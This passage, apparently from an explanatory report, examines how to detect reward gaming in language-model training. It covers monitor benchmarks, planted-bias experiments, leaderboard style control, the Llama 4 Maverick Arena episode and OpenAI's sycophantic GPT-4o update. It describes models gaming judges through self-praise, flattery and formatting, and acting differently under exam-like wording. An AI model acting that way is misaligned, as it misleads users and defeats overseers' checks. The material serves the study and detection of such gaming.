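AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still flag many clean outputs. If the monitor added 40 points to every probability, its AUROC would still be 0.89, but it would flag two of the three clean outputs. A developer also needs to know the false-positive rate at the threshold the monitor will use.

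### Six monitors on one benchmark

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets of reward gaming into one benchmark. The researchers tested six inexpensive models as monitors on six of the datasets, which supplied 5,021 outputs, about half of them gamed. The monitors saw the task and the output but not the label or where the example came from. Testing one monitor on all the outputs cost less than $5, or about a tenth of a cent per output.

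The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which had an AUROC of 0.960 but became unavailable before the researchers could test it on every dataset. The tool-use column covers two datasets, MALT, from the evaluation organization METR, and TRACE, which is unrelated to the TRACE score based on shortened reasoning. In both datasets, an AI agent works through a task over many turns.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate | Accuracy, style gaming | Accuracy, tool use | Accuracy, other datasets |
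|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 95.3% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 94.7% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 91.3% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 90.8% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 66.2% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four strongest monitors in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on tool use than on the other datasets. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, the published figures imply that the detection rate fell from about 94% to 70%, while the false-positive rate rose from about 2% to 10%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the tool-use datasets also differ from the others in length, subject, format and how their creators obtained examples of gaming. The benchmark also joined each transcript's messages without marking who wrote them, which may have made long exchanges harder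 to follow.

Real agent transcripts could be harder still, because the researchers excluded anything over 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of MALT's 572 transcripts. It is also hard to find exactly where gaming happened. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) gave monitors 169 transcripts of AI agents doing research and asked which commands were reward gaming. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the gaming commands in an average transcript, and 70% of the commands it named were correct. Its average F1 was 0.65.

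### Why 95% on style gaming says little about subtle cases

An accuracy of 95% on style gaming is weak evidence that persuasive wording can be detected. Quan and colleagues define style gaming broadly, as exploiting features such as keywords, formatting or length, but they used a rule to label every example of it "verbosity padding". They did not sort the examples by how subtle they were.

Some of the examples come from School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset of short tasks whose prompts state a flawed way of scoring the answer. For most tasks, GPT-4o wrote one answer that exploits the scoring and one that makes an honest attempt. One task is to write a recommendation letter, scored partly on how many positive words it contains. The gamed letter piles up superlatives instead of giving evidence. The rest of the style examples are answers to literary questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote when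 prompted to game them.

These examples are easier than most real cases in two ways. The prompts in School of Reward Hacks state what the score rewards, so a monitor can check whether the answer exploits that feature. In ordinary training, nobody has written down that the judge gives higher scores to closing lists or a confident tone. The answers also come from models that were trying to game the score, which tends to produce exaggerated text. A policy that has drifted for 600 steps may write answers that each look ordinary.

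The free-text part of the benchmark has no examples of flattery. Those appear only in the multiple-choice questions, which the researchers did not use to test the six monitors. The results also don't show whether a monitor would notice an invented source in an otherwise good answer.

### What the monitor reads and what it learned from

Many transcripts include the model's written reasoning, and removing it can improve or worsen detection. With a small monitor, Qwen3.5-4B, removing the reasoning raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849. With Qwen 3.5 Flash, on a separate set of 800 outputs, it lowered AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950. The reasoning may have contained useful evidence but also distracted or persuaded the weaker monitor. When the monitors saw only the reasoning, their AUROCs were much lower, between 0.588 and 0.655.

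When transcripts are long, developers may be tempted to have one model pick out suspicious passages for another to judge. When Qwen 3.5 Flash did both jobs, its AUROC was 0.958, nearly as high as with the full transcript. When GPT-5 Nano picked the passages, AUROC fell to 0.879 because it left out evidence that the stronger model needed.

Training a monitor on known examples can also give a false impression of progress. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, holding out each dataset in turn. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. But on School of Reward Hacks, one of the two sources of style examples, training on other kinds of gaming lowered AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729. On new examples from the training datasets, AUROC was 0.997, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the problem was solved.

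### When gaming is rare

About half the outputs in the benchmark are gamed, but the share in real use may be far lower. Suppose a developer runs a monitor on 10,000 outputs, 1% of which are gamed. Assume the monitor detects 90% of gamed outputs and has a false-positive rate of 3.5%, close to Qwen 3.5 Flash's performance on the whole benchmark.

| | Gamed | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 347 | 437 |
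| Not flagged | 10 | 9,553 | 9,563 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 437 flags, or 21%, are correct. On a set that is half gamed, about 96% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. The difference is that here there are 99 clean outputs for every gamed one, so even a small false positive rate produces most of the flags. Gaming would have to reach about 3.7% of outputs before half the flags were correct.

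The flags are still useful for deciding what to read. A reviewer who reads the 437 flagged outputs will find gaming in about one in five, compared with one in a hundred for a random sample. But it would be a mistake to report that 4.4% of outputs are gamed, or to punish the policy automatically for every flag.

A higher threshold produces fewer wrong flags but misses more gaming. If it lowered the detection rate to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%, the monitor would produce 60 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones. Requiring a second monitor to agree would help even more if the two made independent errors. At the original rates, this would leave 81 correct flags and 12 wrong ones. But two language models are likely to flag many of the same clean outputs, so the real improvement would be smaller.

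### Estimating how common gaming is

A developer who knows the monitor's error rates can work backwards from the share of outputs it flags. If p is the share of outputs that are gamed, then

flag rate = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

and rearranging gives

p = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (4.37% − 3.5%) ÷ (90% − 3.5%), or about 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

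The estimate is imprecise when gaming is rare. Sampling error in the flag rate adds a margin of plus or minus about half a percentage point. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate adds another 0.8 points or so if the developer measured that rate on about 2,450 clean outputs, as in the benchmark. Together, these errors mean the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

Drift causes a worse problem because it can change the error rates. The developer in this table keeps assuming a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. All the figures are invented.

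| Situation | Gamed | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flag rate | Estimated share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 1% | 90% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Clean answers become longer and look more suspicious | 1% | 90% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Gaming becomes more common but subtler | 2% | 45% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 1.0% |

In the second row, the estimate of gaming nearly triples although actual gaming hasn't changed. In the third, gaming has doubled but the estimate hardly moves. A cumulative-sum chart of the flag rate would raise an alarm for the second row and miss the increase in the third, and it could not show that the alarm was false.

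Error rates vary this much in practice. The 3.5% error rate for Qwen 3.5 Flash is an average of about 2% on most of the benchmark and 10% on tool use. A developer who applied the average to a set of entirely clean tool-use transcripts would estimate that 7% of them were gamed.

The remedy is to have experts check a sample from every checkpoint under comparison, including some outputs that the monitor passed:

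share gamed = flag rate × share of flags that are right + (1 − flag rate) × share of unflagged outputs that are gamed

This formula requires no assumption about the monitor's error rates. The unflagged outputs are the difficult part, because there are many of them and very few are gamed. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain about one gamed output. If the experts found none, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 29 gamed outputs among the 9,563. The experts also need sources and enough time, or they too will miss gaming in persuasive answers.

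### Planting a known bias

Expert checks are expensive and can be wrong, and no one can say afterwards exactly when a natural case of gaming began. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting the flaw themselves. For example, measuring the exploitation rate requires a panel of judges to decide which credits are false, but researchers who plant a flaw already know what counts as exploiting it.

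There are several ways to create test cases with known gaming. *Aligning Autoresearch* inserted gaming commands into some real transcripts, which shows exactly where the gaming is but not how a policy would have come to do it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds loopholes into TextArena, a collection of text games, so that a program can record whether an agent uses them. Neither method is designed for gradual changes in writing.

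For those, a bias in the reward is more suitable. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose split of a judge's score into quality, bias and noise appeared earlier, released a training environment called CHERRL. It gives the policy this reward:

proxy reward = quality score + 0.5 × bonus

One judge grades the answer against a rubric and gives it a quality score from 0 to 1. A second judge, using the same underlying model, checks only for one planted trait and sets the bonus to 1 if the trait is present and 0 otherwise. If the trait is self-praise, an answer that praises itself and has a quality score of 0.4 gets a total of 0.9, more than an answer with a quality score of 0.8 and no self-praise. The policy receives only the total, but the researchers record both parts.

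They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical conversations from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. On each dataset they planted four biases, one per run:

- **Lexical:** particular words or phrases, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench
- **Tone:** warm or reassuring closing remarks
- **Self-praise:** statements that the answer is good or meets the user's needs
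- **Format:** a rigid structure in three parts

The policy learned to game the reward in six of the eight runs. It did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that the policy rarely wrote in these ways on those tasks, so training would have had little to reinforce.

Some models that learned to game the reward still scored higher than before training. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Its score fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bias, but rose to 44.4 with the lexical bias and 43.2 with the tone bias. These last two gains were smaller than the gain without a planted bias, which is harder to notice than a loss.

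A general benchmark can also fail to show the damage. After the model was trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias, its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, dropped from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, its score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the learned habits misled the Arena-Hard judge.

### Dating the onset

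Even when both parts of the reward are visible, it is hard to say exactly when gaming begins. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest step at which the average gap between the proxy reward and the quality score passes one threshold and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the planted trait passes another. Since each bonus adds 0.5, an average gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers receive the bonus.

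They repeat this with 12 combinations of thresholds and take the most common result as the reference onset. The range of results shows how sudden the change was.

| Bias and dataset | Reference onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Lexical, HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Lexical, VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
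| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The self-praise runs show that a check can miss gaming if it stops too early. They would have appeared free of gaming for more than 450 steps, but then self-praise became habitual within a few steps.

The format bias spread much more slowly. On VerInstruct, the share of answers with the three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, while on HealthBench the lexical habit went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format bias spread. The likely reason is that the structure was hard for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked for each trait directly, the policy produced the format 66% of the time and the other traits at least 95% of the time.

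### Which biases the policy exploited sooner

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a trait tends to accompany good answers before gaming starts. The researchers calculate it from the first 60 training steps, counting an answer as good if its quality score is above 0.5:

odds ratio = odds of the trait among good answers ÷ odds of the trait among other answers

Suppose 20 of 200 good answers contain "feel free", so the odds are 20 to 180, or 0.11. If 15 of 300 other answers contain it, the odds are 15 to 285, or 0.053. The odds ratio is about 2.1, so the phrase is more common in good answers. A ratio below 1 would mean that it is more common in the other answers.

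Wang and colleagues conclude that policies exploit a bias sooner when the trait it rewards tends to appear in good answers. The proposed mechanism is plausible. Those answers score well anyway, so training makes the trait more common even before the bonus has much effect. If the trait tends to appear in poor answers, the bonus has to outweigh their lower quality scores.

But the evidence is thin. It rests on six runs, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between odds ratio and onset. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. The runs also aren't fully independent, because the two with the lowest ratios both involve self-praise. The highest ratios are only just above 1, so the table supports only the narrower claim that policies were slow to exploit a trait associated with poor answers.

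Further runs by the same team weaken the finding. They retrained two of the biases with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5. With the smaller bonus, the lexical bias on HealthBench had an odds ratio of 0.79 and started at step 133, while the format bias on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.88 and started at step 316. With the larger bonus, the bias with the lower ratio again started earlier. The paper says that the relationship held at every bonus size, but the opposite happened at two of the three.

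How often the policy already writes in a given way could matter more than the odds ratio. Two phrases could have the same ratio, but training has many chances to reward one that appears in 10% of early answers and almost none to reward one that appears in 0.01%. The researchers use rarity to explain why two runs showed no gaming, so it could also help explain the differences in timing.

### An agent that reads training logs

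A monitor that grades one answer at a time can't detect that a phrase has gone from rare to universal. Wang and colleagues therefore built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), which searches the log of a whole training run. The log includes the step, prompt, answer, rubric and total score, but not the two parts of the reward.

RHDA has four groups of tools, which it uses to read answers from any step, check for common signs of gaming, run its own Python analyses, and record its hypotheses. It typically compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy has learned to do, and counts how often that happens at different steps. It then narrows the search to the period when the count rises. If the checks support none of its hypotheses, it should stop without raising an alert.

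The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor that reads three answers, including their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table shows each method's total error over the six gamed runs. The third column counts only the steps by which a date fell outside the reference range.

| Method | Total error, in steps | Steps outside the range | Runs missed |
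|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 in three runs | 172 | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 300 in three runs | 255 | 3 |

With Qwen3.5-plus, RHDA was off by 20 steps on average. Most of this error came from the gradual format run, where it placed the onset at step 383. The reference onset was step 301, though 383 is still within the range. RHDA cost about 5 cents per run on average. The fixed monitor cost far less, but it read only 48 answers and judged each step separately, so it was unlikely to detect a trend.

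RHDA's lead over Claude Code with the same model depends largely on one run. For the lexical bias on VerInstruct, RHDA was off by 16 steps and Claude Code by 104. Without that run, RHDA's total error would be 104 steps and Claude Code's would be 94, slightly better, although RHDA would still have fewer steps outside the ranges. The comparison shows that an agent can date these changes from logs, but not that RHDA's special tools are much better than a general agent's.

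RHDA can also date the onset of gaming correctly but explain it wrongly. In the HealthBench lexical run, it dated the onset to within five steps and found the phrase "feel free", but it described the problem as growing length. With Qwen3.5-397B instead of Qwen3.5-plus, it attributed gaming through self-praise to a formatting template. A developer who acted on either explanation might penalize length or formatting and leave the actual bias in place.

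The search can also fail. In an exploratory test with another model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints. It correctly reported gaming but dated the onset to the final step, 631, when the reference onset was step 116.

The most important missing figure is the false alarm rate. Every run in the comparison contained gaming, so an agent that always reported gaming would have missed none. The two runs in which the policy ignored the planted bias would have been natural controls, but the reported comparison does not include them. Even two clean runs would have been too few, since an agent would have to raise no false alarms in about 60 clean runs to show with reasonable confidence that its false alarm rate is below 5%.

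It would take less work to run a check on existing logs. The researchers report that no gaming had occurred in the first 60 steps of these runs, so a developer could give the agent only those steps and ask whether gaming has begun. This would test whether the agent reports gaming when there is none. These short logs would be an easier test than a full run in which the policy's style changes for good reasons, so the developer should also include successful training runs in which experts have confirmed that the policy improved.

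### How closely planted biases resemble natural ones

CHERRL is more realistic than a dataset of answers written to show particular habits, because the policy discovers each habit through ordinary reinforcement learning. Similar habits also arise when no one has planted a bias. Wang and colleagues cite other rubric-based training projects in which policies learned to praise themselves or write longer answers.

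The size of the bonus is less realistic, because 0.5 is half of the quality scale. In the peer-review experiment described earlier, rewording raised a judge's comprehensiveness rating by only 0.38 points on a five-point scale, about a tenth of the range. A smaller bias would probably take longer to exploit. When the researchers cut the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3, the lexical habit on HealthBench began at step 133 instead of step 91.

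The bonus is also all or nothing, and it never diminishes. A judge with natural biases might like one reassuring sentence and dislike five, so the policy would settle on a moderate habit that is harder to detect. Natural biases also occur together. A policy might become slightly longer, slightly more confident and slightly more flattering, with no single trait rising enough to stand out. The published tests of RHDA used only one planted bias at a time and included no runs with natural biases.

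Most importantly, a program can recognize the planted traits by matching patterns in the text, and the researchers used such matches to set the reference onsets. Pattern matching can't detect an omitted objection or a plausible invented statistic. To test a monitor on this kind of gaming, a developer could plant a bonus for answers that cite a source, whether or not it exists, and then check every citation against a catalogue. The developer would still have ground truth, but the monitor would have to detect more than style.

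The quality score in CHERRL comes from a language model judge that has its own biases. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 sampled steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is small compared with a bonus of 0.5, but it would be nearly as large as a natural bias of 0.1. The approach therefore works best for strong, deliberate flaws. If a monitor misses those, a developer has good reason not to trust it with weaker ones, but a monitor that finds them may still miss natural gaming.

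## Deciding whether a gain is gaming or improvement

A developer can know exactly how a policy's answers changed without knowing whether they got better. Suppose the new answers have numbered steps and a warmer tone, and people rate them more highly. The higher rating is deserved if the steps help a reader reset a router, but not if they make a wrong dosage look carefully checked. Counting style features can't distinguish these cases, because both answers have the same style.

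### When style is worth having

One useful test is whether a style helps readers tell correct answers from wrong ones. In this invented example, three groups of readers judge the same answers in three styles. Half the answers are correct.

| Style | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraph | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Numbered steps | 85% | 30% | 57.5% |
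| Confident tone | 85% | 55% | 70% |

Numbered steps make readers better judges, perhaps because a missing step is easier to spot, but they lower overall approval. A confident tone makes readers worse judges, yet a reward based on approval would favour it. Style can also save readers time or comfort them, and those benefits need to be measured separately.

Policies can exploit a style even when it is useful. In the experiments with planted biases, policies were slowest to exploit the trait that tended to appear in poor answers.

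People also want different things. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed users' votes on the comparison site Chatbot Arena and found that preferences differed mainly over readability, length, tone and formatting. Caoui inferred tastes from the prompts, so this preliminary study can't fully separate differences between people from differences between tasks.

An average can hide such differences. Suppose a closing summary makes an answer one point better for 60% of users and one point worse for the other 40%. Adding summaries to every answer raises the average by 0.2 points, while adding them only for the users who like them raises it by 0.6. A positive average effect is therefore weak evidence that a habit should be used in every answer.

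Sometimes the style is what the user asked for. Arena, the organization that runs Chatbot Arena, had a language model label the tone of replies and compared how often each tone won. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative replies also did so 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some users ask the model to mock them, in which case a harsh reply is a good one.

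### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Some leaderboards try to remove the effect of style statistically. Two well-known methods from 2024 are length-controlled AlpacaEval, which adjusts a judge model's verdicts for answer length, and Chatbot Arena's style control, which adjusts human votes for length and formatting.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the Arena's method, which LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site, published that August. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chatbot a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for the difference in style. With length as the only style feature, the formulas are

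probability that A wins = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × z)

z = (tokens in A's answer − tokens in B's answer) ÷ (tokens in both answers)

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and γ measures how much voters favour longer answers. Dividing by the combined length makes the same gap count for more between short answers. A 20-token gap gives a z of 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

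A program finds the strengths and γ that together best fit all the votes. If the longer answer wins more often than the two chatbots' strengths predict, γ is positive.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, A's answers always have 600 tokens and B's 400, and γ is 1. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to 0.41 inside σ. Length accounts for 0.2 of this, which leaves 0.21 for the difference in strength. With answers of equal length, A would win about 55% of votes. Correcting for length shrinks A's lead from 70 points to 36 on the usual rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

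The real version also had terms for headers, bold text and lists, but length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Leaderboards have since adjusted for more features. In April 2025, Arena tried adjusting for emoji and tone. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records two corrections in May 2026 for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default for text in late October 2026.

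An adjustment for style that suits one kind of task may not suit another. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers and ordinary chat differently, and it returned the search leaderboard to the unadjusted method while it studied these effects.

### How adjustment can remove real value

The adjustment assumes that style and quality are separate, but sometimes what makes an answer better also changes its style. Suppose model A includes a worked explanation in half its answers and model B in a tenth, and the two are otherwise equally good. An explanation doubles an answer's length, and readers prefer answers with one only because it helps them understand.

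| Which answer has an explanation | Share of comparisons | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 45% | 80% |
| Only B's | 5% | 20% |
| Both or neither | 50% | 50% |

A deserves its 62% of the votes because it explains things more often. But the difference in length predicts the result perfectly in every row of the table, so a ranking adjusted for length would put A and B level. When only one answer has an explanation, z is plus or minus a third, and a γ of about 4.2 gives exactly the 80% and 20% shown.

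If the explanations were empty padding that impressed readers, the votes could be the same, and the adjusted ranking would be right. The developer therefore needs other evidence, such as whether readers who saw an explanation could solve a similar problem afterwards. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that written reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. They propose randomized trials, and the swap test is one such trial.

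Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) contains a possible real case. The leaderboard it describes adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. An answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load.

Scale AI suggests that users take a wait as a sign of careful thought. But some slow models did reason for longer, and among the Claude models the longer reasoning helped on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the adjustment also took away some credit for that improvement. With all three adjustments, the model came third.

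Adjustment can also remove too little. A length term doesn't correct for a confident tone or invented sources, so a policy that gains votes through them keeps that advantage.

### Llama 4 Maverick on the Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and announced that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena. The experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard, but it was not the model people could download.

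Testers soon complained that Maverick did much worse elsewhere. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It fell from second to fifth under style control, and it also dropped when LMArena adjusted for emoji and tone. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

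The blogger Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". However, nothing indicated that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven performance on early technical problems.

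Meta used the experimental version's rating to promote a different model, which was misleading regardless of how the experimental version earned that rating. It is harder to say whether the experimental version gamed the votes, because users did prefer its answers, and some may have found its chatty, well-organized replies more useful.

The two versions may have differed in ways other than style, so the fall from second to 32nd does not measure the effect of style. The fall to fifth measures only what length and formatting could explain. None of these rankings shows whether the experimental version answered more questions correctly, which a developer would most need to know.

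Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The Decoder notes that many models had nearly equal scores and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from capability tests, the released model ranked 15th of 101 at launch. The lists contain different models, so the two ranks aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think the released model was unusually weak for its time.

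Selection can raise a rating even when no model has improved. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 model variants that Meta tested privately on the Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and sampling error gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants differ in style, choosing the highest-rated one also selects for the style voters like, much as best-of-n sampling does with answers.

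Collecting new votes after release corrects for a variant that scored well by luck, but not for one that was selected for its style. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the rating of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough votes come in after release. Singh and colleagues asked for more, including permanently publishing every variant's score.

In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This result can't show whether the model improved at the questions people ask on the site or learned what the test's judge prefers.

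Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper. Arena disputed some of the paper's claims. In response to the criticism that large companies' models appeared more often, Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI gave two accounts of the flattering GPT‑4o update it released in the same month. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second account, published on 2 May, was more specific. It said that, besides the reward based on users' ratings, the update was meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

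OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. Memory also made it worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. The company called this an early assessment. Neither account describes retraining the model without one of the changes, which would have tested the explanation directly.

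Before release, the safety evaluations that could block an update tested mainly for direct harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT‑4o for some time, but the hands-on tests did not explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI later said it had been wrong to trust the good test results over some testers' unease. The user trial was also not fully independent of the reward. The reward included users' ratings, and the trial measured users' ratings and preferences, so a model that won approval by flattery would do well on both.

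On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. Fully restoring the previous model then took about 24 hours. OpenAI also said it would treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer an optional early trial to users who wanted to give direct feedback. It also promised to announce subtle updates, since it had not announced this one in advance.

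Testers' unease about an update works better as a reason to investigate than as an automatic veto. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. They will be uneasy about 26% of all updates, and only 31% of those will be bad, so a veto would mostly block good updates. A specific test can separate the bad updates from the others that made testers uneasy.

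To test for flattery, the developer can ask each factual question in two versions. The user claims to believe the correct answer in one version and a wrong answer in the other.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the user is right | 82% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the user is wrong | 74% | 58% |
| Difference | 8 points | 32 points |

Average accuracy falls only from 78% to 74%, but the difference quadruples. Accuracy could even rise on a test in which most users happened to be right. Personal conversations rarely have a known correct answer, so the developer can instead describe the same quarrel to the model from each person's point of view and check whether it flatters each speaker by taking their side.

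OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help when users stop enjoying agreement over time, but a person might stay satisfied for months with reassurance that does them no good. The company noted that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and proposed letting them choose among personalities. Each personality then needs its own checks, as the Nerdy reward later showed.

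### Reading several kinds of evidence together

No single measurement can establish whether a gain is gaming or improvement, but some combinations of measurements rule out more explanations than others. The proxy reward has risen in every row of this table.

| Reference reward | Swap test | Expert accuracy | Later user outcomes | Most likely reading | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
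| Up | Mostly content | Up | Better | Real improvement | The users or their questions also changed |
| Flat or down | Mostly style | Flat | No better | Gaming through style | The style helps in a way nobody measured |
| Up | Mostly style | Flat | Better | Clearer presentation | Users are more satisfied but no better informed |
| Up | Mostly style | Down | Worse | Gaming that also sways the reference judge | The experts' sample was unusually hard for the new version |
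| Flat or up | Mostly content | Down | Worse | Invented or misleading content | The rewrites changed some claims |
| Down | Mostly content | Up | Better | Improvement that the reference judge undervalues | The experts and users saw mostly easy questions |

Expert accuracy and later outcomes usually deserve the most weight because wording influences them less. But they are slow and expensive to measure, so samples tend to be small. A flat result may mean only that the sample was too small to detect a change.

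The wording of a test prompt can itself change a model's output. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. On code-repair tasks, the exam-like wording made the model better at putting its answer in the required format, but no better at repairing the code. The study tested only one model and checked the repairs by matching patterns rather than running the code. Even so, a developer should score format and content separately and use prompts that resemble real use.

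Outcomes can also mislead. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks AI agents by what happens in real sessions, such as whether users download files or express disapproval. One of its measures originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none. Arena changed the measure in September 2026 to count every reply it could judge.

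### A mixed case

Suppose an accounting company has a model that answers small businesses' tax questions. After further training, its answers are better organized and sound more certain, and the company has to decide whether to release the new version. The figures in this example are invented, and the margins are for 95% confidence.

| Evidence | Old | New | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score, out of 10 | 6.8 | 7.6 | +0.8 |
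| Reference judge's score, out of 10 | 6.5 | 6.9 | +0.4 |
| Accuracy, from experts on 400 questions | 75% | 78% | +3 points, ±4 |
| Wrong answers that customers believed, on 60 questions both versions got wrong | 40% | 60% | +20 points, ±18 |
| Customers who asked again within a week, from 5,000 assigned at random to each version | 20.0% | 18.4% | −1.6 points, ±1.5 |

In a swap test, style accounted for 0.5 points of the training judge's 0.8-point gain, and content accounted for 0.3. The reference judge's smaller gain is consistent with this split.

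The new version correctly answered 40 questions that the old one got wrong, and the reverse happened on 28. If the company had no strong expectation beforehand, the new version would be about 93% likely to be more accurate. But customers are more likely to believe the new version's wrong answers than the old version's.

Multiplying the share of answers that were wrong by the share of those that customers believed gives the share of all answers that misled someone. This was 25% × 40%, or 10%, for the old version and 22% × 60%, or about 13%, for the new one. The calculation assumes that customers would react to other wrong answers as they did to the 60 in the test. Allowing for sampling error, the new version is about 91% likely to mislead more people than the old one.

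Random assignment rules out a change in the customers as the cause of the fall in repeat questions, but the fall could still come from either better answers or more misleading ones. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask again, and may learn of the mistake only when the tax office writes months later. The rise in misleading answers is large enough to explain the fall, so we can't use the fall to tell whether the gain is gaming or improvement.

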